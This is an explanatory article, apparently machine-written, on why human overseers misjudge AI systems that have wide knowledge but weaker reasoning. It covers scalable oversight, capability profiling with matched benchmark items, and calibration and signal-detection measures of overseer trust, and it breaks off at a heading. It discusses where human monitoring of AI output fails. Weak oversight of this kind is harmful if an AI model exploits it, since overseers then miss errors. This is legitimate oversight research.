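# Overseers' misplaced trust in AI systems with wide knowledge and weaker reasoning

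## What it means to trust an AI system correctly

Trust in an AI system is a person's belief that the system's output is correct. It matters most for overseers, the people who decide whether to accept, correct or reject that output, such as a lawyer checking a drafted brief, an engineer reviewing code, or a paid rater whose verdicts a company uses to train its next model. Research on trust began with autopilots and factory controllers. Much of it now concerns how people misjudge large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots and assistants. Overseers often take the models' wide knowledge and fluent prose as signs of sound reasoning, and so confidently accept wrong answers.

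Suppose an analyst at a health ministry tests an AI assistant by asking it ten factual questions about measles vaccination, including storage temperatures, the incubation period and the year a second dose entered the national schedule. She looks up each answer and finds all ten right. Then she asks whether the ministry should send text-message reminders to parents across the country. The assistant replies that districts in last year's pilot had higher uptake than the rest, that reminders therefore work, and that the ministry should extend them. The uptake figures are accurate, but districts volunteered for the pilot, and the volunteers already had higher uptake before the reminders began, so the comparison doesn't show whether reminders work. The analyst approves the recommendation because the assistant answered all ten factual questions correctly.

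Her ten checks tested recall, which is producing facts or procedures that a system has already learned. The eleventh question required reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion by steps that must follow logically, even in unfamiliar cases. If she had asked whether a fixed budget would do more good as reminders or as mobile clinics, the question would have required judgment, or weighing options when there is no answer key. All eleven answers were fluent, meaning that a reader could follow them easily, whether or not they were true.

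An AI system can hold most of the epidemiology literature and still miss the effect of letting districts volunteer. In *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (Scientific American, 2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi imagines a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never encountered a body. The doctor's vocabulary and cadence would be right, and patients might well find the explanations comforting, because readers are primed to trust fluency.

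### Trust and reliance

At the eleventh question, the analyst trusted the argument in that she believed it, and relied on it when she signed it off. Overseers can do either without the other. Someone with four hundred outputs to clear by the evening may approve most of them without much belief in them, and a pharmacist who fully believes a dosage calculation may still redo it because the rules require it.

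*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review from which much later work takes its definitions, distinguishes trust from reliance using a chain borrowed from social psychology. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behavior if time, workload and circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behavior. Trust in this sense is broader than a belief about one answer, since it covers whether an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The narrower belief is more useful to someone who checks outputs, because they can find out later whether the answer was right.

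Some experimental evidence supports separating trust from reliance. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on people who look for health information, cites evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty change how far people rely on an AI system but leave their trust in it much the same. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do. Inferring trust from what people do is also unreliable. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to label what users wrote next in 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. When the chatbot had made a claim or recommendation that a user could check, users asked for support or disputed it 28.7% of the time. This does not show that users trusted the chatbot the other 71.3% of the time, because the labels record only the visible reply. A user who checked the claim in another tab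 and carried on counts as accepting it, and so does one who never believed the answer and lost interest in arguing.

An overseer should trust an AI system's output when it is right and distrust it when it is wrong. Suppose an assistant gets 90 of 100 answers right. An overseer who accepts all 100 lets through ten errors, as many as if there were no overseer. Accepting wrong answers like this is called over-reliance. If the overseer instead rejects all 100, 90 right answers are lost, and rejecting right answers is called under-reliance. Raising or lowering trust across the board mostly reduces one of these problems while increasing the other.

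Calibration and discrimination both matter in an overseer's confidence. Calibration is how closely her stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. Discrimination is her ability to tell the system's correct answers from its wrong ones. If the system gets 90 of 100 answers right, an overseer who says she is 90% sure of each one is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because she can't identify any of the ten errors.

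### From autopilots to language models

These ideas come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is choosing to switch it on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads operators to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how it affects people, so that the operator's job becomes whatever tasks are left over, as it has for many people who now check AI output.

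They found that disuse commonly starts with false alarms, often because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the fault is. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours and the alarm sounds wrongly once in every 100 hours, operators will get roughly a hundred false alarms for each real one and learn to ignore the alarm. Software that flags suspicious AI output for human review has the same problem.

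Lee and See collected cases of both too much trust and too little. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take manual control even as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after the navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. People who are inclined to trust automation can also be better at noticing its failures. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman found in 1993 that people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures in one condition, against 18.7% for the others. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, but say this needs more study.

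Lee and See's review describes functional specificity, the idea in it most useful to the analyst at the ministry. An operator whose trust has high functional specificity trusts each function or mode of a machine according to what that function can do, while an operator whose trust has low specificity applies one level of trust to the whole system. The analyst had good evidence about one function, recall, and used it to justify trusting another. Lee and See add that trust should also change over time, as circumstances change what the machine can do. For a language model, those circumstances include an update by its developer, which may alter the system overnight without changing its name or chat window.

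Functional specificity is easier to achieve with an autopilot than with a language model. A ship's autopilot does only a few things, and anyone can check the chart to see whether the ship is off course. Lee and See describe three kinds of information that can support trust: how the automation has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it for. An operator can learn all three about an autopilot. A language model's performance record combines hundreds of different tasks, its workings are hard to inspect even for specialists, and its designers built it for almost anything a user might ask.

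Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that this generality fosters an illusion of universal competence. A model can state a fabrication as fluently, and often as confidently, as a fact, so readers can't tell the two apart by tone. They cite the lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. Anyone could have found that error by looking up the cases, but the ministry's analyst could have looked up every figure in the argument about reminders and found nothing wrong.

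In conversation, an AI system can also mention evidence without supplying it. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the checkable answers in their collection invoked research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, while 1.33% included a written web address. The saved conversations may lack some source links that users saw on their screens, so the true gap is probably smaller. Even so, a phrase like "according to official guidance" gives an overseer a reason to believe an answer without a source to check.

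### What scalable oversight is for

An overseer can make up for much of this by redoing the work from scratch. That becomes impossible when a system acts faster than a person can review its work or operates outside the reviewer's expertise, a problem *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a more capable system. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) wanted these methods to keep providing reliable labels, reward signals or critiques after models reach broadly human-level performance. Researchers at Google DeepMind prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also mean merely covering many cases, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity*.

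Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that human feedback should be as good as it would be if the person giving it understood every reason the system had for its output and had unlimited time to reflect. Their example is a contract of several thousand pages drafted by an AI, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check against what the client wanted. If a second AI points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can read those lines and quickly decide whether the flaw is real. Most proposals similarly break a question that is too hard for a person into smaller ones that the researchers hope a person can answer. However, Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions.

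Training on an overseer's verdicts depends on those verdicts being informative, which means she approves a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. If she approves 80% of each, a developer cannot use her approval to tell them apart, and training on it cannot make a model more correct. Using a crowd or another model as the judge does not remove the difficulty. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) observes that people without training in a field cannot reliably decide whether an analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound. The paper also found that a frontier model used as a judge without calibration agreed far less with the consensus of experts, however its developers worded the instructions.

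An overseer's average accuracy can hide a loss of information. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave 3,957 questions on safety-relevant tasks to committees of three human raters and to AI models. Unassisted committees were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. The two erred on some different questions, so a perfect referee choosing between their answers would have been right 78.0% of the time. Committees of other raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and each with a short rationale. Their overall accuracy was similar, at 61.7%, but on the questions that Sonnet got wrong they were right only 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the unassisted committees. The comparison is observational, so the assistance may not account for the whole difference. The result is still worrying, because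 an overseer is most needed when the AI is wrong.

### Where the gap lies, and what an overseer has to do about it

People can learn to trust a language model for some tasks and doubt it for others. Bowman and colleagues had participants answer hard exam questions with the help of a chat assistant and showed them the right answer after each one. The participants came to trust the assistant largely on facts and to distrust its long chains of reasoning and especially its arithmetic. One participant noted that it could do calculus despite being poor at arithmetic. With the assistant's help, participants answered 75.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 57.2% on their own.

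Participants probably learned where to be careful by seeing the right answers afterwards, which overseers on real work seldom do. Even with that feedback, they were overconfident. On the exam questions where their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, they were right 81% of the time. The assistant could also recall facts wrongly. One participant asked it about a 1939 experiment on leadership styles, starting a fresh conversation for each question to catch it contradicting itself. The assistant confidently ruled out the correct answer, and the participant believed it.

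The profile that overseers learned, of wide knowledge and weaker reasoning, is also out of date. Frontier systems of late 2026 reason very well where something can check the answer, so an overseer who still doubted all their mathematics would reject good work. Whether a system is weak at reasoning depends on the task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as judging whether a picture contains a bus, which nearly anyone can do. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that human approval does not indicate correctness on fuzzy tasks where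 human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety. In physics, later experiments exposed such errors, including the long-held belief in the luminiferous ether, but an overseer who approves a dangerous system may have no chance to correct the mistake.

The ministry has to profile the assistant by testing its recall, reasoning and judgment separately, on the kinds of question its staff will ask. It also has to measure the analyst's trust, by mixing in answers that somebody has already verified and recording which ones she accepts. These two steps come first because the ministry needs the profile to know how much trust the assistant deserves on a given task, and the measurement to tell whether a new display or training course has brought the analyst's trust closer to that level. It then has to design the display, deciding for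 example whether she sees a finished argument or only the evidence behind it, and train the people who will use it. For questions beyond her expertise, the ministry also needs to choose a protocol such as debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge.

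## Testing a system's recall, reasoning and judgment separately

Benchmarks are the usual way to find out what an AI system is good at. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, typically scored by the share the system gets right. The ministry's analyst can quickly look up her assistant's scores, but she can't tell from them whether to trust its argument about text-message reminders, because a right answer adds the same amount to the score whether the system remembered it or worked it out.

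In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) place tasks on a continuum according to how much a system has to transform information to reach the answer. The continuum runs from tasks that only require finding a fact to those that require comparing, calculating or inferring. Many science questions require a system to recall a law and then apply it, and a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed.

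*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how benchmarks that developers present as tests of reasoning contain questions from all along this continuum. One question in MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, asks what the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof is called. The answer, "appeal to ignorance," is a term that a person has to have learned and can't derive. A question in another benchmark, LogiQA, describes a study in which a special education program for young children improved their chances at school, and asks what is wrong with concluding that every child should have it. The answer is that many children in the study had already received other schooling, a flaw much like the one the analyst missed. Even this question tests reasoning less well if a system has practiced on thousands like it. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a system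 trained on three math problems of some type may have to reason about the fourth, while one trained on 10,000 may complete the next from familiarity.

The choice of benchmark can also reverse a comparison. *IsoSci* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) compared two older OpenAI models: o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, and GPT-4o-mini, which it did not. o3-mini led by 19.2 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but trailed by 19.2 points on the science questions in MMLU. An overseer who looked up only one of these benchmarks would choose a different model depending on which one it was.

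Published figures can also change. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it changed the hallucination rate in its announcement (roughly how often a model states something false as fact) from 4.2% to 2% within about three hours, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The figure for the previous model fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available models' performance.

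### Keeping the steps and changing the facts

Matched items are more informative. These are pairs of questions that place the same demand on one ability and different demands on another, so a difference in performance points to the second ability. For example, the analyst could rewrite the pilot report to be about an invented disease in an invented country, with new figures that support the same argument. Nothing the assistant has memorized about measles would help it with the new version. If it did much worse, she would know that its performance on the real report depended partly on familiarity.

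Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, did this with the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program. They prepared 12 questions about each article, turned the article into a template, and filled the template ten times with invented names, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent. Events had to stay in the same order, and related numbers had to add up, as when an article reports fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died. Some questions only require finding an answer in the text. The rest require arithmetic, reasoning about dates, or other inference.

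All nine models tested did worse on the invented versions. Accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points on reasoning questions whose answers changed along with the names and numbers. The largest drop on a single question type was 15.7 points, for a small open model, OLMo-3 7B Instruct, on inference questions. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.67% to 92.30% across all questions, which raised its error rate from 4.3% to 7.7%. An overseer who decided how much to check by watching the model answer questions on famous subjects would encounter nearly twice as many errors as she expected on obscure ones.

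Tighidet and colleagues found that only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions matched the fact in the original article, so the models seem to have rarely ignored the text and recited the real fact. They conclude that familiarity affects reasoning in a more complicated way than copying. However, they checked only errors on the invented documents. A model might answer from memory when a document concerns the real Apollo program and work from the text when it doesn't, which would widen the gap between the two versions without producing any copied facts.

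Some of the loss came from reading rather than reasoning, since unfamiliar names also lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 9.3 points on questions whose answer was stated in the text. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, lost 7.0 points on each kind of question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 7.8 points on reasoning questions and 3.1 on questions that only required finding the answer, which is better evidence of a problem with reasoning.

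When Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the details with invented ones, accuracy fell as the invented share rose towards half, then partly recovered as that share rose further. A document that mixes familiar names with unfamiliar facts seems to be harder than one that is wholly new. Much real work involves such mixed documents, including any revised vaccination schedule for a disease well covered in the model's training data. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort did not remove the accuracy gap between real and invented documents, which was 3.1 points at the lowest setting and about 4.4 at the other two.

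### Keeping the steps and changing the field

Abdaljalil and colleagues instead built 144 pairs of problems. The two problems in each pair come from different sciences and need the same sequence of steps but, by design, no shared knowledge. In one pair, for example, the solver uses the ideal gas law to find the pressure of a gas, then a formula from chemistry to find the acidity of a solution. Both problems require the solver to recall a formula, substitute the given values and compute.

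They used the pairs to ask why models do better when they reason at length. They compared a reasoning configuration with a standard one in five cases. In two cases the configurations were the same model with its reasoning mode on and off, and in three they were different models. A gain is a problem that the reasoning configuration got right and the standard one got wrong. If longer reasoning improves the steps themselves, they argue, gains should appear on both halves of a pair, because the steps are the same. If it mainly helps a model to retrieve knowledge, gains should appear on one half only. Their measure is the share of pairs with a gain on only one half:

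$$p_{\text{know}} = \frac{k_s + k_t}{k_s + k_t + k_b}$$

Here *k_s* is the number of pairs with a gain on the first problem only, *k_t* the number with a gain on the second only, and *k_b* the number with a gain on both. Across the five comparisons, these totaled 41, 22 and 6. Of the 69 pairs with a gain, 63 had a gain on only one problem. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that 91.3% (63/69) of the gains from reasoning depend on knowledge.

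That conclusion doesn't follow, because gains are rare and would seldom occur on both problems in a pair even if knowledge had nothing to do with it. The reasoning mode of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, produced gains on the first problem in 14 of 144 pairs and on the second in 7. If those gains were independent, the expected number of pairs with both would be 14 × 7 / 144, or about 0.7. The same calculation for all five comparisons gives a total of about 1.9 two-sided pairs, so about 97% of all pairs with a gain would be one-sided. The observed share was lower, at 91.3%. There were six two-sided pairs, compared with about two expected by chance, which is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion, that some of the benefit carried over from one science to another. However, the same result could have arisen because the two problems in some pairs were equally hard or shared a question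 format.

Many of the gains may have been noise. Switching on reasoning corrected 21 of Qwen3-32B's answers but made 20 correct ones wrong. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, it corrected 8 and made 9 wrong. Random changes would also produce similar numbers of corrections and new errors, and would nearly always affect only one item in a pair at a time.

The items have faults too. In one sample pair, one problem asks for a probability about oxygen intake and the other for a probability about salt concentration. Both require knowledge of the same statistical theorem, and the answer key gives 0.6247 for each. The correct answer to the salt problem is about 0.878, so a model that solved it would be marked wrong. In another sample pair, the first problem gives the diameters of a pipe, which the solver has to square, while the second gives the areas directly, which saves a step. Three AI models checked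 every pair, and two human experts checked a sample of 50 candidates.

All the models in these comparisons were old by late 2026, so the result would be weak evidence about current systems even if the inference were sound. The design is still useful, but anyone who reuses it should count losses as well as gains, and compare the number of two-sided gains with the number expected by chance.

### How quickly a profile goes out of date

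A profile gives each ability its own score. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea from intelligence testing. It divides general intelligence into ten abilities, following a theory of human cognition, and scores OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) out of ten on each. In this scheme, on-the-spot reasoning means solving new problems that learned habits and procedures don't cover.

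| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

The description "knows a great deal but can't reason about anything new" fitted GPT-4 but was badly wrong for GPT-5. The only reasoning points GPT-5 missed were two of the four for finding hidden rules and the single point for adapting to feedback. The scores are coarse, and they depend partly on who grades them, because the scheme specifies only kinds of task and people assess the answers by hand.

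In the memory retrieval row, both models scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding false statements, despite their high marks for knowledge. One example question is what key strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign, and the right response is that he never fought there. A test of recall therefore has to cover what a system makes up when there is nothing to remember, as well as what it knows.

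AI systems have become much better at reasoning about unfamiliar problems since GPT-5. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. R&D World reported that every frontier system tested scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% with the standard software, and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it matched and surpassed people in how few actions it needed. Because the same model produced both scores, an analyst may be working with something closer to the lower-scoring setup if the ministry's own software discards the model's reasoning between steps.

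As of late 2026, AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics and can complete long software tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. In these fields, a proof checker or test suite can show whether an answer is right.

Systems also do well at some tasks that people would call judgment, provided that they receive a score after each attempt. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments in AI research. The model decided what to try and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate agent wrote all the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. On eight open-ended tasks, the best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert, needing less than half as much computing to reach the same score. The estimate is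 imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), but the whole interval favors the model. AI judgment therefore does not lag behind that of experts on every task.

For ordinary office work, however, the results are different. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index.

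### Judgment without an answer key

When an answer can't be checked, researchers have to build the answer key from people's opinions, and the first difficulty is that people disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 experiment proposals that an AI model had written in response to short descriptions of a research problem. At first the researchers' preferences agreed 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Among the revised preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, agreement rose to 68%. The team kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and limited how often any proposal appeared, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with the key on these pairs an estimated 77%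 of the time.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the key on 60% of the pairs. The rest ranged down to about 41%, and Baig and colleagues could not distinguish any of them from guessing, since a score on 92 pairs has a margin of error of about ten points. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, but the other models did not improve consistently. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Baig and colleagues note that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

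Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different problems, which implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same problem. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the problem, although they had been instructed not to focus on it. An overseer can correct an error with a known direction more easily than a random one. The comparison between models and people also somewhat favors the people, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a partner and the models had not.

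TASTE tests whether models can tell which of two proposals is better. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, tested whether models can tell if a single proposal is sound, meaning that its experiments could test its hypothesis. They took 1,099 machine learning papers submitted to a major conference, ICLR, removed the results, and labeled each remaining plan as strong or weak by the reviewers' soundness scores. Twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, approved on average 91.8% of the strong plans and 74.0% of the weak ones, so their approval carried little information. If half of an overseer's proposals were sound, a proposal that a model approved would have only about a 55% chance of being sound.

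A stricter prompt didn't solve the problem. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong, approval of weak plans fell to 19.9%, but approval of strong plans also fell, to 36.2%. GPT-5.4, which had been the best at spotting weak plans under the ordinary prompt, rejected every plan. The new instruction mostly changed how readily the models approved any plan, and uniformly raising or lowering an overseer's trust has the same problem.

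The reviewers had seen the papers' results and the models had not, so Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans without seeing the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans these researchers judged weak. But when Ho and colleagues inserted a severe mismatch between hypothesis and experiment into 100 strong plans, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The models seem to miss subtler flaws, which are also the ones a human overseer is most likely to miss.

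In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) reduced published articles to short pitches containing only the question and the theory. They then asked models and journal editors to identify the prestige tier of the journal that published each article. There were four tiers, so guessing would score 25%. On 120 pitches in management research, 11 frontier models averaged 31.1%, and a majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members reached 41.6%. A small open model that the researchers had trained on several thousand past examples reached 59.2%.

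The small model's success suggests that the frontier models' weakness isn't a fixed limit of the technology, since the pitches contained enough information for a model to do much better. It is less clear whether the small model learned which ideas are good or which topics prestigious journals like to publish. The editors' low score raises the same doubt about the answer key, which may reflect the journals' preferences more than the quality of the ideas.

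All three answer keys record what people decided, not whether the research turned out to be correct or useful, so a model would lose marks for disagreeing with the experts even if it had noticed something they missed. The results support the claim that, without special training, the models tested don't reproduce expert judgment on these tasks, but they are weaker evidence that the models judge badly. An overseer should still be cautious about relying on an AI system's judgment here, because she has no independent evidence that it is better than the experts'.

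### Building a profile for one's own task

The ministry can build its own profile of the assistant with a few hundred items and some help from people who know the field.

1. Collect real requests from past work, and note whether a good answer to each needs recall, reasoning, judgment or a mixture. This shows which abilities matter most and keeps the test close to the job.

2. For recall, write questions whose answers staff can look up, and include some with a false premise, such as a question about the side effects of a vaccine that doesn't exist. Record wrong answers and invented answers separately.

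3. For reasoning, write matched items. One version of the pilot report might say that districts volunteered, and another that the ministry chose them by lottery, with every figure the same. Only the lottery version gives good grounds for concluding that reminders work, so an assistant that draws this conclusion from both hasn't taken the design of the pilot into account. Then repeat the exercise with invented places and numbers. A person should check every item. Tighidet and colleagues had an AI draft their questions and answers, and their human checkers had to intervene in almost half.

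4. For judgment, ask several experienced colleagues to choose between options independently, then let them discuss and revise. Keep the cases on which they are confident, and measure how often they agree with colleagues who were not part of the discussion. If the colleagues agree only 75% of the time, a system that matches them 70% of the time is doing about as well as they are. Show the system each pair in both orders.

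5. Run the test in the software that staff will use, with the same prompts, documents and settings. Where the system approves or rejects things, count bad items approved and good items rejected separately, since a single accuracy figure can hide a system that approves nearly everything.

6. Report a separate score for each ability, with its margin of error. On 100 items, a score of 90% has a margin of about six points either way, and a score near 50% has a margin of about ten. Small differences between two systems, or between two versions of one system, will often mean nothing.

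The ministry should keep its test items private so they don't end up in a later model's training data, and rerun them whenever the developer updates the model.

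## Measuring whether an overseer trusts the right answers

Suppose the ministry's profile shows that the assistant answers 95% of recall questions and 70% of reasoning questions correctly. The ministry still doesn't know whether the analyst trusts the assistant less on reasoning, or whether she can pick out the reasoning answers that are wrong. To find out, the ministry can give her answers that experts have already checked and compare her verdicts with theirs.

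A cheaper option is to audit the oversight arrangements without testing the overseer. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast two ways to check compliance. An auditor with a checklist would confirm that overseers have received a warning about overtrusting AI and that a stop button exists. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor a system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they caught its errors. Empirical tests take more money and expertise, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. But the analyst could meet every requirement on the checklist and still approve the argument about text-message reminders.

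### Building the test

The best test items are answers that the assistant gave to real requests. Jain and colleagues built their test from 1,918 sentences in answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users, and had careful raters label each sentence accurate or inaccurate. They used single sentences because these were easier to label reliably than whole responses. The ministry could ask about one inference at a time, although this wouldn't show how well the analyst finds a flaw in a long briefing.

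If real errors are scarce, the ministry can plant some. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 tasks in which an assistant recommends a restaurant that has to meet several criteria, such as price and good service. Each task had one version with a correct recommendation and one in which the restaurant failed exactly one criterion. A customer review that revealed the failure was always on screen. The overseers were five language models, but the design would also work with people.

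When an overseer rejected a bad recommendation, Chen and colleagues also recorded whether the overseer named the criterion it had failed. Overseers did so in 98% of cases. Asking for a reason is worthwhile because a merely suspicious overseer will reject some wrong answers without noticing what is wrong with them.

Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones, as they were for the models in *SoundnessBench*, so the ministry should score the two kinds separately.

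For each item, the analyst first gives her own answer. She then sees the assistant's answer, states how likely it is to be correct, from 0% to 100%, and accepts or rejects it. The confidence question has to be about the assistant's answer. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) asked people how confident they were in their own final response, which suits a study of self-assessment but doesn't measure trust. Someone who overrules the assistant may be very sure of her response because she thinks the assistant is wrong.

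She also needs some practice before the test, but should get no feedback during it. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, gave participants two practice items, one with correct advice and one with incorrect advice, and told them how they had done. They gave no feedback on the 24 test items, so that participants' trust would not shift during the test. If the test has a "not sure" button, the ministry should decide beforehand how to score that answer. Jain and colleagues counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong rating.

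### The calibration gap

Suppose the analyst takes a test with 100 recall items and 100 reasoning items. The assistant is right on 95 of the recall items and 70 of the reasoning items. Her average confidence in its answers is 93% on recall and 90% on reasoning.

The calibration gap is her mean confidence minus the share of answers that are correct:

$$\text{calibration gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \;-\; \frac{\text{number of correct answers}}{N}$$

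Here *N* is the number of items and *p_i* is the probability she gave that the assistant's answer to item *i* was correct. She is overconfident in the assistant if the gap is positive and underconfident if it is negative.

Her gap is 93 − 95 = −2 points on recall and 90 − 70 = +20 points on reasoning. If the ministry pooled all 200 items, her gap would be 91.5 − 82.5 = +9 points. A manager who saw only the pooled figure might tell her to be a little more skeptical of everything, which would widen her recall gap and leave her much too confident on reasoning.

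The pooled gap also depends on the mix of items. If the test had 180 recall items and 20 reasoning items, and the gap on each kind stayed the same, the pooled gap would be +0.2 points. The analyst would look almost perfectly calibrated, though she would still be just as overconfident about reasoning.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Even a gap of zero wouldn't show that she can identify the errors, so the ministry also has to measure discrimination. On the reasoning items, she accepts 63 of the 70 right answers and 24 of the 30 wrong ones. These give two rates:

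$$H = \frac{\text{right answers accepted}}{\text{all right answers}} = \frac{63}{70} = 0.90 \qquad F = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all wrong answers}} = \frac{24}{30} = 0.80$$

*H* is the hit rate and *F* is the false-acceptance rate. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise, combines these into a measure of discrimination and a measure of bias. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed analyzing human oversight in this way. The formulas, as Benk and Miller (2026) give them in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, are:

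$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

*Z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so *Z*(0.50) is 0 and *Z*(0.84) is about 1. The measure of discrimination, d′ ("d prime"), is zero when an overseer accepts the same share of right and wrong answers, and rises as the difference between the two rates grows. The criterion, *c*, measures how readily she accepts answers of any kind, and is negative when she leans toward accepting.

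For the analyst, *Z*(0.90) is 1.28 and *Z*(0.80) is 0.84, so d′ is about 0.44 and *c* is about −1.06. Under the theory's usual assumptions, if she saw one right and one wrong answer side by side, she would pick the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Chen and colleagues instead define a hit as the rejection of an error. This leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of *c*, so anyone comparing values of *c* between papers should check the definition.

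She makes 69 correct decisions on the reasoning items, accepting 63 right answers and rejecting 6 wrong ones. If she had accepted every answer without reading it, she would have made 70.

The criterion can move while accuracy stays the same. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a set of words contained a given theme, with different kinds of AI help or none. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation from the AI needed less evidence than people who worked alone to say a theme was present. An organization that tracked only accuracy would have missed this change, even though it affects which mistakes people make.

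### Switching and holding firm

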